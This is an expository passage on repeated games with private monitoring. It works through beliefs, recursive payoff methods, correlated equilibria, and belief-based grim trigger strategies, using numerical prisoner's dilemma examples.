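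Suppose there are three firms, and firm 1 receives the signal d with probability 0.9 if at least one of the other two has cut its price, and never otherwise. Firms 2 and 3 are supposed to keep their prices up, but they cut by mistake with small probabilities η₂ and η₃. After d, firm 1's posterior weights on "only firm 2 cut", "only firm 3 cut" and "both cut" are in the ratio η₂(1−η₃) to η₃(1−η₂) to η₂η₃. As the mistakes become rare, the last weight vanishes relative to the other two, so in the limit firm 1 must believe that exactly one rival cut. It assigns probability r to firm 2 and 1−r to firm 3, where r is the limit of η₂/(η₂+η₃). A fourth firm with the same kind of signal would have to hold the same r, because one sequence of mistakes generates everybody's beliefs.

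Some weaker equilibrium concepts allow more beliefs. *Structured Equilibria for Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information and Dependent Types* (Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos, 2020) uses a version of perfect Bayesian equilibrium in which a player may update beliefs arbitrarily after an event of probability zero, so firm 1 could believe that both rivals had cut.

Consistency still allows r to be any number from 0 to 1, depending on which kind of mistake dies out faster, and firm 1's threat to retaliate may be credible for some values of r and not for others. The refinement in *Agnostic Sequential Rationality* (Milchtaich, 2026) requires a strategy profile to be a sequential equilibrium with every consistent belief system, which here means for every r. This seems reasonable when nothing in the game favors one r over another.

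In *Bounding Equilibrium Payoffs in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2016) require strategies and beliefs in infinitely repeated games to converge separately for each period rather than uniformly over all periods. They call this definition relatively permissive, and it can only enlarge the set of equilibrium payoffs.

With full support, every sequence of mistakes leads to the beliefs that the updating rule already gives. Player i's own mistakes cancel out of Bayes' rule just as her strategy does, the others' mistakes vanish in the limit, and K stays positive throughout.

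### Beliefs about beliefs

Player 2 also has a belief about player 1, and it affects what he wants to do. But as long as the strategies are fixed, player 1 doesn't need to track that belief separately. Player 2's strategy maps his history to his action, so she can predict his play from the probabilities she assigns to his histories. These also determine the probabilities she assigns to his possible beliefs, because his belief is a function of his history.

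For example, suppose both players initially choose σ_C with probability 0.74375 and σ_D otherwise, and player 1's history after one period is (C, c). Each row below is one of the four histories player 2 may have.

| Player 2's history | Probability she gives it | His belief that she is following σ_C |
|---|---|---|
| (C, c) | 0.867 | 0.867 |
| (C, d) | 0.096 | 0.219 |
| (D, c) | 0.033 | 0.096 |
| (D, d) | 0.004 | 0.024 |

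The two right-hand columns together are her second-order belief, a probability distribution over his beliefs. She can derive her third-order belief and all higher-order beliefs from the same list of histories. When every player's strategy is a known function of history, beliefs over histories determine the whole hierarchy of beliefs.

The list of possible histories grows every period, so theorists try to summarize each player's past by her belief and let her strategy depend on that alone. The hierarchy then becomes a problem, as Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos describe. If player 2 acts on his private belief, player 1 has to form a belief about that belief to predict his actions. If she then acts on hers, he has to form a belief about it, and the chain continues for as long as the beliefs at each step are private. It stops once the beliefs at some step are public, or are publicly known functions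 of those at the previous step.

The chain of beliefs about beliefs can stop early. In one such game, an unknown state V never changes, each player privately receives noisy observations of it, and everyone sees everyone's actions. The observations are independent given V, so anyone who knew V and had watched the actions could work out how likely player j is to hold each belief. Player i's private information matters only through the probability she assigns to each V. Her belief about j's belief is therefore a known function of her own belief and public facts, and the chain needs no third step. Under private monitoring the actions are hidden too, and players are uncertain about one another's ever-longer histories rather than a fixed state, so the chain doesn't generally stop in this way.

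Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011) keep the hierarchy of beliefs in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, a paper from artificial intelligence. Each agent has beliefs about the physical environment and about models of the other agents, and those models can contain beliefs of their own. With unlimited nesting, an agent can compute only approximately optimal plans, so the paper defines a version with finitely many levels. Each agent does what is best given the behavior it anticipates, and the framework does not require equilibrium.

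How much the higher levels of belief matter depends on the game. *Best Response Convergence for Zero-sum Stochastic Dynamic Games* (2025) studies two players who repeatedly compute best replies to each other, with each round enlarging the belief that each player has to track. *Best Response Dynamics for Zero-Sum Dynamic Games with Partial-Asymmetric Information* (2026) applies the same kind of method to a simulated chase and reports that the pursuer's average cost was 107.54 after one round and 104.52 after eight. Deeper reasoning on both sides thus lowered the pursuer's cost by just under 3 per cent, so the evader would do better if both players stopped after one round.

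Bhaskar and Obara's strategies depend on beliefs, but player 1 never has to compute a distribution over player 2's beliefs. A player cooperates when her belief μ is above the indifference point and defects when it is below. Starting at 0.74375, a player who has cooperated and seen only c always has a belief above that number. A first d lowers her belief to at most 0.420, and defecting afterwards keeps it low. Acting on the belief therefore produces the same behavior as following σ_C or σ_D, provided that the indifference point lies between one half and θ. Player 1 needs only μ, the probability that player 2's belief is still above the indifference point.

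### Where the forward and backward calculations meet

Suppose that player 1 has the belief 0.74375 and follows σ_C. Today she gets 1 if he cooperates and −0.5 if he doesn't, so today's part of her value is

0.5 × [0.74375 × 1 + 0.25625 × (−0.5)] = 0.3078.

She receives c with probability 0.695. Her belief is then 0.867, and continuing with σ_C is worth 0.867 × 0.880 + 0.133 × (−0.263) = 0.728. With probability 0.305 she receives d, her belief falls to 0.219, and she switches to σ_D, which is worth 0.219 × 0.789 = 0.173. The discounted future is

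0.5 × (0.695 × 0.728 + 0.305 × 0.173) = 0.2794.

The two parts add up to 0.5872. Averaging the full-history values with today's belief gives the same number directly:

0.74375 × 0.8801 + 0.25625 × (−0.2632) = 0.5872.

The direct average uses only the current belief, while the recursion uses two future beliefs, and Bayes' rule makes them agree.

Her average belief next period is 0.695 × 0.867 + 0.305 × 0.219 = 0.669, a tenth lower than 0.74375. It falls because μ refers to player 2's current position, and a cooperating partner receives a false d and leaves σ_C a tenth of the time. Her belief about a fixed fact, such as which strategy player 2 started with, would not change on average.

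### Linear for a fixed plan, convex for the best one

The value of any fixed plan is linear in the belief μ, as it was for σ_C and σ_D, and it remains so with more histories or states because it is still a sum weighted by the belief. *Solving POMDPs by Searching in Policy Space* (2013) has the same structure for partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), which are decision problems with a hidden state. For a plan with finitely many internal states, one solves a system of linear equations, with one equation for each pair of a plan state and a hidden state. Each plan state then has its own value, which is linear in the belief. The four values V_CC, V_CD, V_DC and V_DD are an example with two plan states and two positions for the partner.

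A player who can choose her plan picks the one whose payoff line is highest at her current belief. Her best payoff is therefore the maximum of several straight lines, which is convex and bends upwards where the best plan changes. When player 2 follows σ_C or σ_D, one of three plans is optimal at every belief player 1 could hold.

| Player 1's plan | Value if he is following σ_C | Value if he is following σ_D | Best when μ is |
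|---|---|---|---|
| Defect for good (σ_D) | 0.789 | 0 | below 0.744 |
| Grim trigger (σ_C) | 0.880 | −0.263 | 0.744 to 0.977 |
| Cooperate, ignore the next signal, then σ_C | 0.883 | −0.382 | above 0.977 |

The last plan is best only near certainty, where one d is almost surely a false alarm.

To find the best plan in general, one solves an equation in which the two recursions appear together. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi give it for POMDPs. In the notation used here it is

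V*(μ) = max over a of { (1−δ) E[u | a, μ] + δ Σ_y q(y | a, μ) V*(χ_ay(μ)) },

where q(y | a, μ) is the probability of receiving the signal y. The updating formula χ carries the belief forward inside the equation, and the unknown function V* brings the values back.

If the game lasts a fixed number of periods, V* consists of finitely many straight pieces. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) credits this result to Edward Sondik and notes that it doesn't extend to the infinite-horizon solution. That solution is still convex, and *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) states that piecewise linear functions can approximate it arbitrarily closely. The three pieces in the example are exact because every belief above 0.977 falls to 0.9 or less after one period.

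Player 1's best value is convex in her belief, so information about player 2's strategy can raise her expected payoff. At a belief of 0.74375 her best value is 0.587. If she knew which strategy player 2 was following, she would get 0.883 with probability 0.74375 and 0 otherwise, or 0.657 on average, a gain of 0.069. A signal that reveals only part of this information is worth less, but it can't hurt her because she could ignore it.

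This holds only while player 2's strategy stays fixed. In equilibrium both strategies must be best replies, and better information changes what each player is willing to do. Sugaya and Wolitzky construct a game in which player 2 is willing to take a risky action because, after his signal, he thinks player 1 was equally likely to have taken either of two earlier actions. With perfect monitoring he would know which one player 1 took and refuse in the unfavorable case, so the players could no longer reach the same total payoff.

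## Why the recursive method for public signals does not carry over

The calculations so far took player 2's strategy as known and found its value to player 1 or her best reply. An economist who studies a cartel usually wants to know which payoffs the firms could reach in any equilibrium, and there are far too many strategies to check one by one. For public signals, *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1990) avoids this search by working with sets of payoffs instead of strategies. Its recursion needs neither private histories nor beliefs, but it requires every player to know which continuation payoffs the others expect, and players don't know this under private monitoring.

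### Today's payoff and a promise

Suppose for now that the two players in the example see one common signal, either G ("good") or B ("bad"). The signal is G with probability 0.9 if both cooperated and 0.1 otherwise. The public history is the list of past signals. A public strategy depends only on that list, and a perfect public equilibrium is a profile of public strategies that form a Nash equilibrium after every public history.

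Take such an equilibrium with the payoffs v = (v_1, v_2). Let a be the actions in the first period and w(y) the pair of continuation payoffs after the signal y. Then, for each player i,

v_i = (1−δ) u_i(a) + δ Σ_y P(y | a) w_i(y),

and for every other action a_i′ that she could take,

v_i ≥ (1−δ) u_i(a_i′, a_−i) + δ Σ_y P(y | a_i′, a_−i) w_i(y).

Wolitzky (2024), in *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*, calls the equation promise keeping and the inequality incentive compatibility. The promises w(y) must also be equilibrium payoffs. Levin (2006), in *Repeated Games II*, compares the arrangement to an employment contract that rewards good results. A court will enforce an employer's promise of money, but the players can promise each other only future play, so that play has to be in their own interest when the time comes.

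In one of Levin's examples, players cooperate after G and defect after B. With the numbers used here, his formulas give each player a payoff of 0.917 when the last signal was G and 0.083 when it was B.

| Payoff | Actions today | Promise after G | Promise after B | Payoff from the other action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.917 | both cooperate | 0.917 | 0.083 | 0.833 |
| 0.083 | both defect | 0.917 | 0.083 | −0.167 |

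Both rows satisfy the two conditions, and every promise in the table is one of the two payoffs that the table generates.

### The operator and its largest fixed point

For any set W of payoff pairs, let B(W) be the set of payoff pairs that some action profile can generate with promises taken from W. W is self-generating if it is contained in B(W), as the two-payoff set above is.

Every payoff in a bounded self-generating set W is an equilibrium payoff. For any v in W, there are actions and promised continuation payoffs that generate v. Each promised payoff is also in W, so it can be generated in the same way. Repeating this step in every period gives each player a public strategy, and no player gains from a single deviation. Boundedness rules out generating v today by promising v/δ tomorrow, v/δ² the day after, and so on, which is the same endless postponement that produced the spurious solutions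 for W_i earlier.

The set E of all perfect public equilibrium payoffs is itself self-generating, because after any public history a perfect public equilibrium continues as another perfect public equilibrium of the same game. E is therefore the largest bounded self-generating set, and E = B(E).

This gives a way to compute E. Start with all feasible payoffs and apply B again and again. Each round can only discard payoffs, and what remains in the limit is E. The example becomes very short if the players must have equal payoffs and can also observe a public coin toss. Feasible equal payoffs run from 0 to 1. Defecting on a cooperator gains 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 today and lowers the probability of G by 0.8, so the promises after G and B must differ by at least 0.25/(0.5 × 0.8) = 0.625. If the best promise available is m, the best payoff that cooperation can generate is

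0.5 + 0.5 × [0.9m + 0.1(m − 0.625)] = 0.469 + 0.5m.

Starting from m = 1, successive rounds give 0.969, 0.953 and 0.945, and the limit is 0.9375. The players reach this limit by cooperating until the first B, then using the coin to defect forever with probability two thirds. Wolitzky derives this "tolerant grim trigger" for a similar game and finds that the best symmetric payoff is the same at every discount factor high enough to sustain cooperation. The calculation above also gives 0.9375 with δ = 0.9.

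Without symmetry the sets are polygons, and they can gain corners quickly from round to round. Karabegovic (2024), in *An algorithm for two-player repeated games with imperfect public monitoring*, turned the method into a program for two players with up to three actions each and up to four signals. Earlier programs had covered perfect monitoring or had let the players pay each other money. Her program switches between describing a polygon by its corners and by the inequalities that bound it, because incentive constraints are easy to add to the inequalities. In a prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0.9, the exact version took about 64 hours to reach the 17th round. A version that smooths the polygon's outline cut this to about ten minutes and converged by the 44th round. The exact version always gives an upper bound on E, but smoothing can lose that guarantee because removing corners from a convex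 polygon makes it smaller.

The program computes that permanent defection is the only equilibrium outcome of that game when δ is 0.8 or below. With Karabegovic's numbers, Wolitzky's formula for the best symmetric payoff gives 2 − (1/3)/(1/6) = 0. Any gain from greater patience must therefore come from treating the players differently, for instance by letting them take turns at defecting.

### Why the posterior drops out

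Players have private information even when the signal is public, because each knows her own past actions. If a player defects and the signal is still G, her partner doesn't know she defected. Her continuation value is still the average of W_i over the others' histories, weighted by her posterior belief μ_i. But if everyone uses public strategies, W_i depends only on the public history, which she knows, so it is the same for every h_−i she considers possible. Since the probabilities μ_i add up to one, the average equals that value whatever her belief. In the example, a player who defected and a player who cooperated both expect 0.917 after G, and neither needs to estimate what the other did.

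When the other players use public strategies, a player loses nothing by doing the same, because her private information doesn't help her predict their play. Wolitzky shows that every sequential equilibrium in pure strategies has the same outcome as some perfect public equilibrium, so restricting attention to public strategies excludes no pure-strategy equilibrium outcomes.

When players randomize, they can hold different beliefs after the same public signal. Suppose each player cooperates with probability 0.5 and the signal is B. A player who cooperated now thinks that the other defected with probability 0.9. A player who defected still puts this probability at 0.5, because her own defection made B equally likely whatever the other player did. If one player acts on her belief, the other may want to act on his. In some games this produces equilibrium outcomes that no perfect public equilibrium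 has.

Barton (2026), in *Purification and Perturbations of Communication and Repeated Games*, gives a reason to doubt equilibria in which players act on private information that doesn't affect their payoffs. If players' preferences are even slightly private, acting on such information is irrational. In games with both public and private signals, all pure equilibria are then perfect public equilibria. This supports restricting attention to public strategies when there is a public signal. When every signal is private, a public strategy can depend only on the date, so a perfect public equilibrium is a sequence of stage-game equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma, players therefore defect in every period.

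### Promises that depend on private signals

If signals are private and both players start with grim trigger, they cooperate in the first period, and their signals then determine how play continues.

| Signals (player 1, player 2) | Probability | Player 1's continuation payoff | Player 2's continuation payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| c, c | 0.81 | 0.880 | 0.880 |
| c, d | 0.09 | −0.263 | 0.789 |
| d, c | 0.09 | 0.789 | −0.263 |
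| d, d | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

We cannot treat each row as a public signal and its two payoffs as the promised continuation payoffs, because promises must be equilibrium payoffs. In the rows with one c and one d, which together have probability 0.18, one player's payoff is −0.263. No equilibrium of the game gives anyone that payoff, since a player who always defects gets at least 0.

The players also don't know which row they are in. After seeing c, player 1 expects a payoff of 0.766 but can't tell whether player 2 also saw c and expects the same, or saw d and expects 0.711 from defecting.

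Player 1's own action also affects her continuation value after a given signal. With a public signal, the continuation value after G was 0.917 whether a player had cooperated or defected. With private signals, suppose player 1 initially believes with probability 0.74375 that player 2 is following grim trigger. If she cooperates and receives c, her continuation value is 0.728. If she defects and receives c, it is 0.076, because player 2 has probably seen her defection. Checking her incentives therefore requires a separate promised value for each combination of her action and signal, and these values must be consistent with what player 2's own promised values lead him to do.

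### Continuation play as a correlated equilibrium

Grim trigger with a certain start is not an equilibrium in this example, because a player who sees d still gives probability 0.9 to her partner's cooperating and would rather carry on. But the difficulty is the same for strategies that are an equilibrium. Suppose again that each player independently starts with σ_C with probability 0.74375 and with σ_D otherwise, which makes the two worth the same. After one period a player's belief is 0.867 if she has cooperated and received c, and at most 0.219 otherwise, so she wants to continue as her strategy prescribes. One period later the players' positions have this joint distribution:

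| | Player 2 follows σ_C | Player 2 follows σ_D |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 follows σ_C | 0.448 | 0.069 |
| Player 1 follows σ_D | 0.069 | 0.414 |

Each player is still following σ_C with probability 0.517. If the players' positions were independent, each would assign this same probability to her partner's cooperating. That is below the indifference point of 0.744, so both would defect. Cooperation lasts into the second period only because the positions are correlated. A player still following σ_C believes with probability 0.867 that her partner is too, while a player following σ_D assigns an average probability of 0.14 to her partner's following σ_C.

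Two players who began the game afresh in period 2 could not correlate their play by randomizing separately. They would need a correlated equilibrium, in which each player first receives a private signal or recommendation, possibly correlated with the other's, and finds it best to follow it. *Private Monitoring with Infinite Histories* (Phelan and Skrzypacz, 2006) describes the continuation of a sequential equilibrium under private monitoring as a correlated equilibrium, with the private histories as the correlating signals. E = B(E) has no direct counterpart because play after the first period is not an equilibrium of the original game.

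The correlation here comes from uncertainty about the first-period actions, since the signal errors are independent. Pai and colleagues allow the signals themselves to be correlated in their theorem on private signals. The theorem shows that when no player affects the signals much, equilibrium play in each period is close to a correlated equilibrium of the stage game, which is slightly weaker than their result for public signals.

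Enlarging the set E to include all correlated equilibrium payoffs would bring the average continuation payoff into it, but that average leaves out what each player expects after each of her own histories, which her incentives depend on. The correlating device also changes from period to period, and Kandori pointed out in 2002 that it becomes ever more complex. In the example, it has to specify a probability for each of 16 pairs of private histories after one period, 256 after two and over a trillion after ten. Grouping histories into σ_C and σ_D avoids this growth here, but someone looking for all equilibria can't assume in advance that the players group them this way.

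Correlation can also help the players by making punishment credible with only a small loss of cooperation. Suppose that before the game a device recommends σ_C or σ_D to each player. It recommends σ_C to both with probability 0.94, to only one of them with probability 0.025 for each, and to neither with probability 0.01. A player who is recommended σ_C believes with probability 0.974 that her partner was too. That is just low enough for a first d to reduce her belief to 0.726, which is below the indifference point, so she is willing to punish. A player who is recommended σ_D believes with probability 0.714 that her partner is cooperating, and she is willing to defect. The recommendations form a correlated equilibrium in which each player gets 0.840, compared with 0.587 when the players randomize independently.

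Grim trigger can be a strict equilibrium under perfect monitoring and yet fail to be even an approximate one under private monitoring that is arbitrarily close to perfect. *Correlated Equilibrium and Private Monitoring* (Ely, 2000) proves that, for a class of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, there are nonetheless correlated equilibria that converge to grim trigger as the noise vanishes, even when the errors are independent. Ely's device resembles the information structure in Ariel Rubinstein's e-mail game, where two people exchange automatic confirmations that occasionally get lost, so neither is ever sure how much the other knows. Independent randomization does not converge to grim trigger in the example, because the indifference point is 0.5 even without noise, so the players would still start by defecting half the time.

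### What still works

The recursion for W_i doesn't require the strategies to form an equilibrium, so it holds under private monitoring for any fixed strategies. The one-shot deviation principle also holds under private monitoring, and Phelan and Skrzypacz state it for finite-state strategies. By this principle, a strategy is a best reply if, after every private history, the player can't gain by deviating once and then returning to it.

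Because of discounting, a player who can gain by departing from her strategy can also gain by departing just once. If a plan with many departures pays, a version that stops after finitely many periods must also pay, because far-off payoffs carry almost no weight. If the last departure in that version doesn't pay on its own, the player can drop it and be no worse off, and then do the same with the one before. If no single departure paid, she would end up back at her original strategy and be no worse off, so the plan could not have paid.

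In the example, after cooperating and receiving d, player 1 assigns probability 0.219 to player 2 cooperating. Her strategy prescribes defecting for good, which gives her 0.173, while cooperating once more and then defecting for good gives her −0.007. This one comparison is enough to check her incentives after this history. Phelan and Skrzypacz stress that the difficulty comes from having infinitely many histories, each with its own belief.

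### Amarante's recursion and the size of its state

Amarante nevertheless gave a recursive characterization of the equilibrium payoff set under private monitoring. He represented the repeated game as a sequence of static games with incomplete information and used a version of dynamic programming for several players. Sugaya and Wolitzky do not dispute this result, but they object that its state space is the set of histories of the repeated game, which grows over time.

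The two positions are compatible, and the choice between them depends on the purpose of the recursion. Any game can be analyzed one period at a time if the state records the full history. The method for public signals is useful because the state is a payoff vector, two numbers in a two-player game, however long the game has run. In the example, a state that lists histories needs a continuation value for each of a million private histories by the eleventh period. Because this list keeps growing, there is no unchanging set on which to iterate the operator to a fixed point. For computing equilibrium payoffs, Sugaya and Wolitzky have the stronger position. They call whether the payoff set has any tractable recursive structure "a major question", leave it open for a given private monitoring structure, and derive a recursive upper bound instead.

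Later recursive results are narrower or require extra conditions. *Sequential decomposition of repeated games with asymmetric information and dependent states* (2018) works backward from the last period and solves a fixed-point equation at every belief about the players' hidden states. Whether that equation has a solution in general remained open. *Information Compression in Dynamic Games* (2024) lets players act on a compressed summary of what they know. If the summaries are "mutually sufficient", at least one sequential equilibrium uses only these summaries. If each player's summary meets the different condition of being "unilaterally sufficient", equilibria that use only these summaries reach every sequential equilibrium payoff. With public signals, too, an equilibrium that uses only the public history always exists, but such equilibria can miss payoffs that need private randomization.

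Zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, have a recursive structure even with private information. In *Games with a Recursive Structure*, a chapter based on a lecture by Jean-François Mertens, Coulomb derives this structure from probability distributions over the universal belief space, which contains every possible hierarchy of beliefs about beliefs. The state in this formulation is far larger than a pair of payoffs.

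Phelan and Skrzypacz (2006) let the game extend infinitely far into the past, which makes the correlating device the same in every period. They then fix a finite-state strategy and apply an operator much like B to sets of beliefs instead of sets of continuation values. This method tests whether a given strategy can be part of an equilibrium, but it does not determine what other strategies might achieve.

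## Trigger strategies whose success depends on beliefs

A threat to punish deters cheating only if the player who has to carry it out will want to do so when the time comes. Under grim trigger, a player must defect for ever after her first d signal. Whether she prefers that to carrying on depends partly on the four values V_CC, V_CD, V_DC and V_DD and partly on her belief μ that her partner is still following σ_C. Bhaskar and Obara combine the two in one expression, the payoff from σ_C minus the payoff from σ_D:

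ΔV(μ) = μ(V_CC − V_DC) − (1−μ)(V_DD − V_CD).

In the example, defecting on a partner who is still cooperating costs a player 0.09067, and cooperating with one who has switched to defection costs her 0.26316. She is indifferent when the two expected losses are equal, which gives the threshold belief

μ* = 0.26316 / (0.26316 + 0.09067) = 0.74375.

Cooperating by mistake costs 2.9 times as much as defecting by mistake, so she wants odds of at least 2.9 to 1 that her partner is still cooperating. When g = l, as here, the threshold has a simple formula,

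μ* = g[1 − δ(1−2ε−ξ)] / [δ(1−2ε−2ξ)],

and it falls as the players become more patient.

### Why pure grim trigger fails

Suppose both players are certain to begin with σ_C. If player 1 cooperates in the first period and receives d, her signal must be wrong, and her belief is still 0.9, well above the threshold. Continuing with σ_C is worth 0.766 to her and punishing is worth 0.711, so she ignores the signal.

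This happens only in the first period. If she receives c in period 1 and d in period 2, her belief falls to 0.45 and she does want to punish. Player 2 may have had a false alarm in period 1 and started defecting in period 2, so her d may be a correct signal rather than a false alarm. In period 1, he has no earlier signal that could have made him defect.

Letting both players ignore the first signal doesn't help. Either player could then gain 0.25 by defecting in period 1 without lowering their later payoffs. The players would also enter period 2 as certain of each other's play as they were in period 1, so they would have the same reason to ignore the next signal.

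Other payoffs or another discount factor don't help either. Bhaskar and Obara show that pure grim trigger is an equilibrium if and only if

ε/(ε+ξ) ≤ μ* < θ.

The left side is the belief after a first-period d, and θ is the level the belief approaches during a run of c signals. If each player errs independently with probability e, the left side is 1−e, which exceeds θ by e²/(1−2e). In the example, the left side is 0.9 and θ is 0.8875. The threshold would have to be above 0.9 and below 0.8875, so no threshold works. With a threshold below 0.9, a player keeps cooperating after a first-period d, and with a threshold above 0.9, she stops cooperating even if her first signal is c.

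### Mixing in the first period

Sekiguchi (1997), in *Efficiency in repeated prisoner's dilemma with private monitoring*, found the first nearly efficient equilibrium for a discounted game of this kind. The players randomize once, at the start, between grim trigger (σ_C) and permanent defection (σ_D). Bhaskar and Obara use the same mixture. Each player chooses σ_C with probability μ* and σ_D otherwise, which makes the other player indifferent between the two and therefore willing to randomize.

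Player 1 may now observe d in the first period either because player 2 cooperated and she misread him, which has probability 0.74375 × 0.1 = 0.074, or because he defected and she read him correctly, which has probability 0.25625 × 0.9 = 0.231. After observing d, she therefore thinks it 76 per cent likely that he defected in the first period. Her belief that he is following σ_C drops to 0.219, and she punishes.

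Even without the mixing, a later d signal gives player 1 reason to believe that player 2 has switched to defection. Sekiguchi (2000) explains why in *On the Role of Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games*. Suppose player 1 has cooperated throughout and seen only c until a d in the latest period. If player 2 is still cooperating, her d is the only wrong signal either player has received. Alternatively, he received the only wrong signal one period earlier, and her d correctly reports his punishment. In the example, the last two periods contribute a factor of 0.81 × 0.09 to the probability of each history, so the two are equally likely. In every other possible history he is already defecting, so she must assign probability at least one half to his having switched.

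Because σ_D is a best reply, each player's equilibrium payoff equals her expected payoff from always defecting. Always defecting gives her 0.789 if her partner starts with σ_C and 0 otherwise, so she expects 0.74375 × 0.789 = 0.587. This is far below V_CC = 0.880 because the probability that both players start by cooperating is only 55 per cent.

Bhaskar and Obara cite a result of Bhaskar's that replaces deliberate randomizing, which may look odd for a firm, with small variations in each player's payoffs for reasons only she knows. There is then an equilibrium in which she cooperates at first for some realizations of her payoffs and defects for others, which looks the same to her partner as the mixture. The argument works because players randomize only at the start and strictly prefer their prescribed action afterwards.

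### Checking the deviations

Under Bhaskar and Obara's rule, a player cooperates when their belief is above μ*, defects when it is below μ*, and mixes when the two are equal. A player's belief starts at 0.74375 and can never exceed 0.8875, so the one-shot deviation principle requires checking single deviations at beliefs up to 0.8875.

If a player's belief is above the threshold, such as the 0.867 that follows (C, c), she could deviate by defecting once and then returning to the rule. After she defects, her belief is at most 0.099 whichever signal she gets, so under the rule she keeps defecting. The deviation is therefore equivalent to σ_D, which gives her 0.684 here, compared with 0.728 from σ_C.

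When her belief is below the threshold, the deviation is to cooperate once. Receiving c afterward sometimes raises her belief back above the threshold. For instance, after a long run of c signals followed by one d, her belief is about 0.42, and cooperating and receiving c would raise it to 0.78. She would then continue with σ_C, so the deviation is equivalent to playing σ_C and is worth 0.217, compared with 0.332 for defecting.

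At lower beliefs, a single c doesn't raise her belief enough for cooperation to pay. From 0.219 it raises it only to 0.645, so she would cooperate once and then defect. This plan is only slightly better than σ_C. At 0.219, σ_C is worth 0.186 less than σ_D, and defecting after c recovers 0.005 of that. The general proof has the same form. The shortfall of σ_C is smaller at the higher belief that follows c, and she recovers only that smaller amount, multiplied by δ and by the probability of c, so she can't make up the difference.

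These steps require 1/2 < μ* < θ. If the threshold is above one half and ε and ξ are below 1/6, a d always triggers punishment. If the threshold were above θ, a player could stop cooperating even after a good signal. For example, with δ = 0.44 the threshold would be 0.914, and a player who started at that belief, cooperated and received c would stop cooperating because her belief would fall to 0.891.

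Defining the strategy by beliefs also settles what a player should do after her own mistakes. If she sees a d but then mistakenly cooperates twice and receives c both times, her belief returns to 0.848. The usual statement of grim trigger requires her to defect forever, which would lower her payoff by 0.037, while the belief-based rule has her cooperate again. Sekiguchi avoids the issue by checking only the histories that occur when players follow the strategy. That is enough for a Nash equilibrium, and with full support every Nash equilibrium has the same outcomes as some sequential equilibrium.

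Sekiguchi's 1997 proof covered only prisoner's dilemmas whose payoffs met a restriction. Obara (1999), in *The Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Private Monitoring*, traces the restriction to the proof's treatment of beliefs. The proof established what a player should do when she was very confident that her partner was cooperating, or very confident that he wasn't, but not in between. Because the payoff difference ΔV is linear in her belief μ that he is cooperating, a single threshold belief separates the two regions, and the restriction on payoffs is unnecessary.

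### Cooperation that requires defection

In *Moral Hazard and Private Monitoring*, Bhaskar and van Damme (1997) find the same need for occasional cheating in a model of trade. Two traders exchange fruit in two seasons. Each can send good fruit, send cheaper bad fruit, or stay out of the market. Good fruit occasionally spoils on the way, and only the recipient sees what arrives.

In a single season, trading bad fruit and not trading at all are both equilibria, and both traders are better off trading. If both could see what arrived, they could sustain trade in good fruit in the first season by trading in the second only if both shipments had arrived in good condition. This fails when each trader sees only the crate she receives and the shipments spoil independently. A trader who opens a crate of bad fruit knows that her partner sent good fruit and that her own shipment probably arrived intact.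 She expects him to trade next season, so she trades too, and nobody ever punishes. As Bhaskar and van Damme put it, cooperation requires defection, because a bad crate is evidence about what the partner sent only if he sometimes sends bad fruit.

In their mixed equilibrium, some traders send bad fruit in the first season and stay out in the second. Suppose sending bad fruit saves a trader 1 and losing the second season's trade costs her 4. She loses that trade only if her partner is a cooperator who would otherwise have traded with her. When spoilage is very rare, she is indifferent between sending good and bad fruit only if her partner is a cooperator with probability one quarter. A harsher punishment would lower this probability. Making spoilage rarer therefore doesn't bring this equilibrium close to full cooperation, and Bhaskar and van Damme prove that no other equilibrium comes close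 either, unless spoilage is sufficiently correlated across the two shipments.

A milder punishment does help. Suppose the traders observe some irrelevant public event between the seasons, such as the weather, and forgive everything if the day is sunny. If this reduces the expected loss from punishment from 4 to 1.25, each cooperates with probability 0.8, and this probability approaches 1 as the loss approaches 1. The traders have to forgive together, because a trader who has seen bad fruit strictly prefers to stay out and so would not forgive at random on their own.

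### Getting close to full cooperation

In the prisoner's dilemma, patience has the same effect as harsh punishment in the fruit trade. When the players put more weight on the future, a defector loses more against a grim trigger player, so her partner must start with σ_C less often to keep her indifferent. The following results are for the mixture with independent errors of ten per cent.

| Discount factor δ | Threshold μ* | Payoff if both mix at μ* | Equilibrium? |
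|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | 0.914 | 0.803 | No, players quit after c |
| 0.45 | 0.883 | 0.762 | Yes |
| 0.50 | 0.744 | 0.587 | Yes |
| 0.60 | 0.535 | 0.342 | Yes |
| 0.90 | 0.188 | 0.031 | No, players ignore some d signals |

The payoff falls toward 0 as δ rises, and a better trigger strategy would not prevent this. Compte (2002), in *On failing to cooperate when monitoring is private*, shows that when players are patient enough, every equilibrium in which they never return to cooperation after defecting gives them close to the mutual minimax. This is the payoff that players can hold each other down to, and it is 0 in the example.

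Patient players therefore have to behave as if they were less patient. If they can observe a public coin toss, they can agree to ignore the past and randomize again whenever the coin comes up heads. Play after a restart doesn't depend on what a player does now, so it can't affect her incentives. With δ = 0.9, the effective discount factor is then 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the players get 0.762, as in the second row of the table.

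Without a coin, the players can use Glenn Ellison's device of splitting the relationship into N separate games, with the first played in periods 1, N+1, 2N+1 and so on. The discount factor within each game is δ^N. With δ = 0.9 and seven games it is 0.478, and each player gets 0.658. Eight games would lower the discount factor to 0.430, where the threshold is too high for an equilibrium. Because N must be a whole number, the players can't choose the most favorable discount factor exactly. Bhaskar and Obara call this an integer problem. It disappears as δ approaches 1, because δ^N can then come close to any value.

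Noise still lowers payoffs under either device. The players need a threshold close to 1 to get a payoff close to 1, and θ must be higher still, so errors have to be rare. With errors of one per cent and a discount factor of 0.35, just above the bound of one third for perfect monitoring, the threshold is 0.958 and each player gets 0.937. Bhaskar and Obara prove that the players can get payoffs as close to 1 as they like if errors are rare enough and either δ is close to 1, or δ exceeds g/(1+g) and there is a public randomizing device. Sekiguchi points out that this result differs from the usual folk theorem, which holds the signals fixed and varies only δ.

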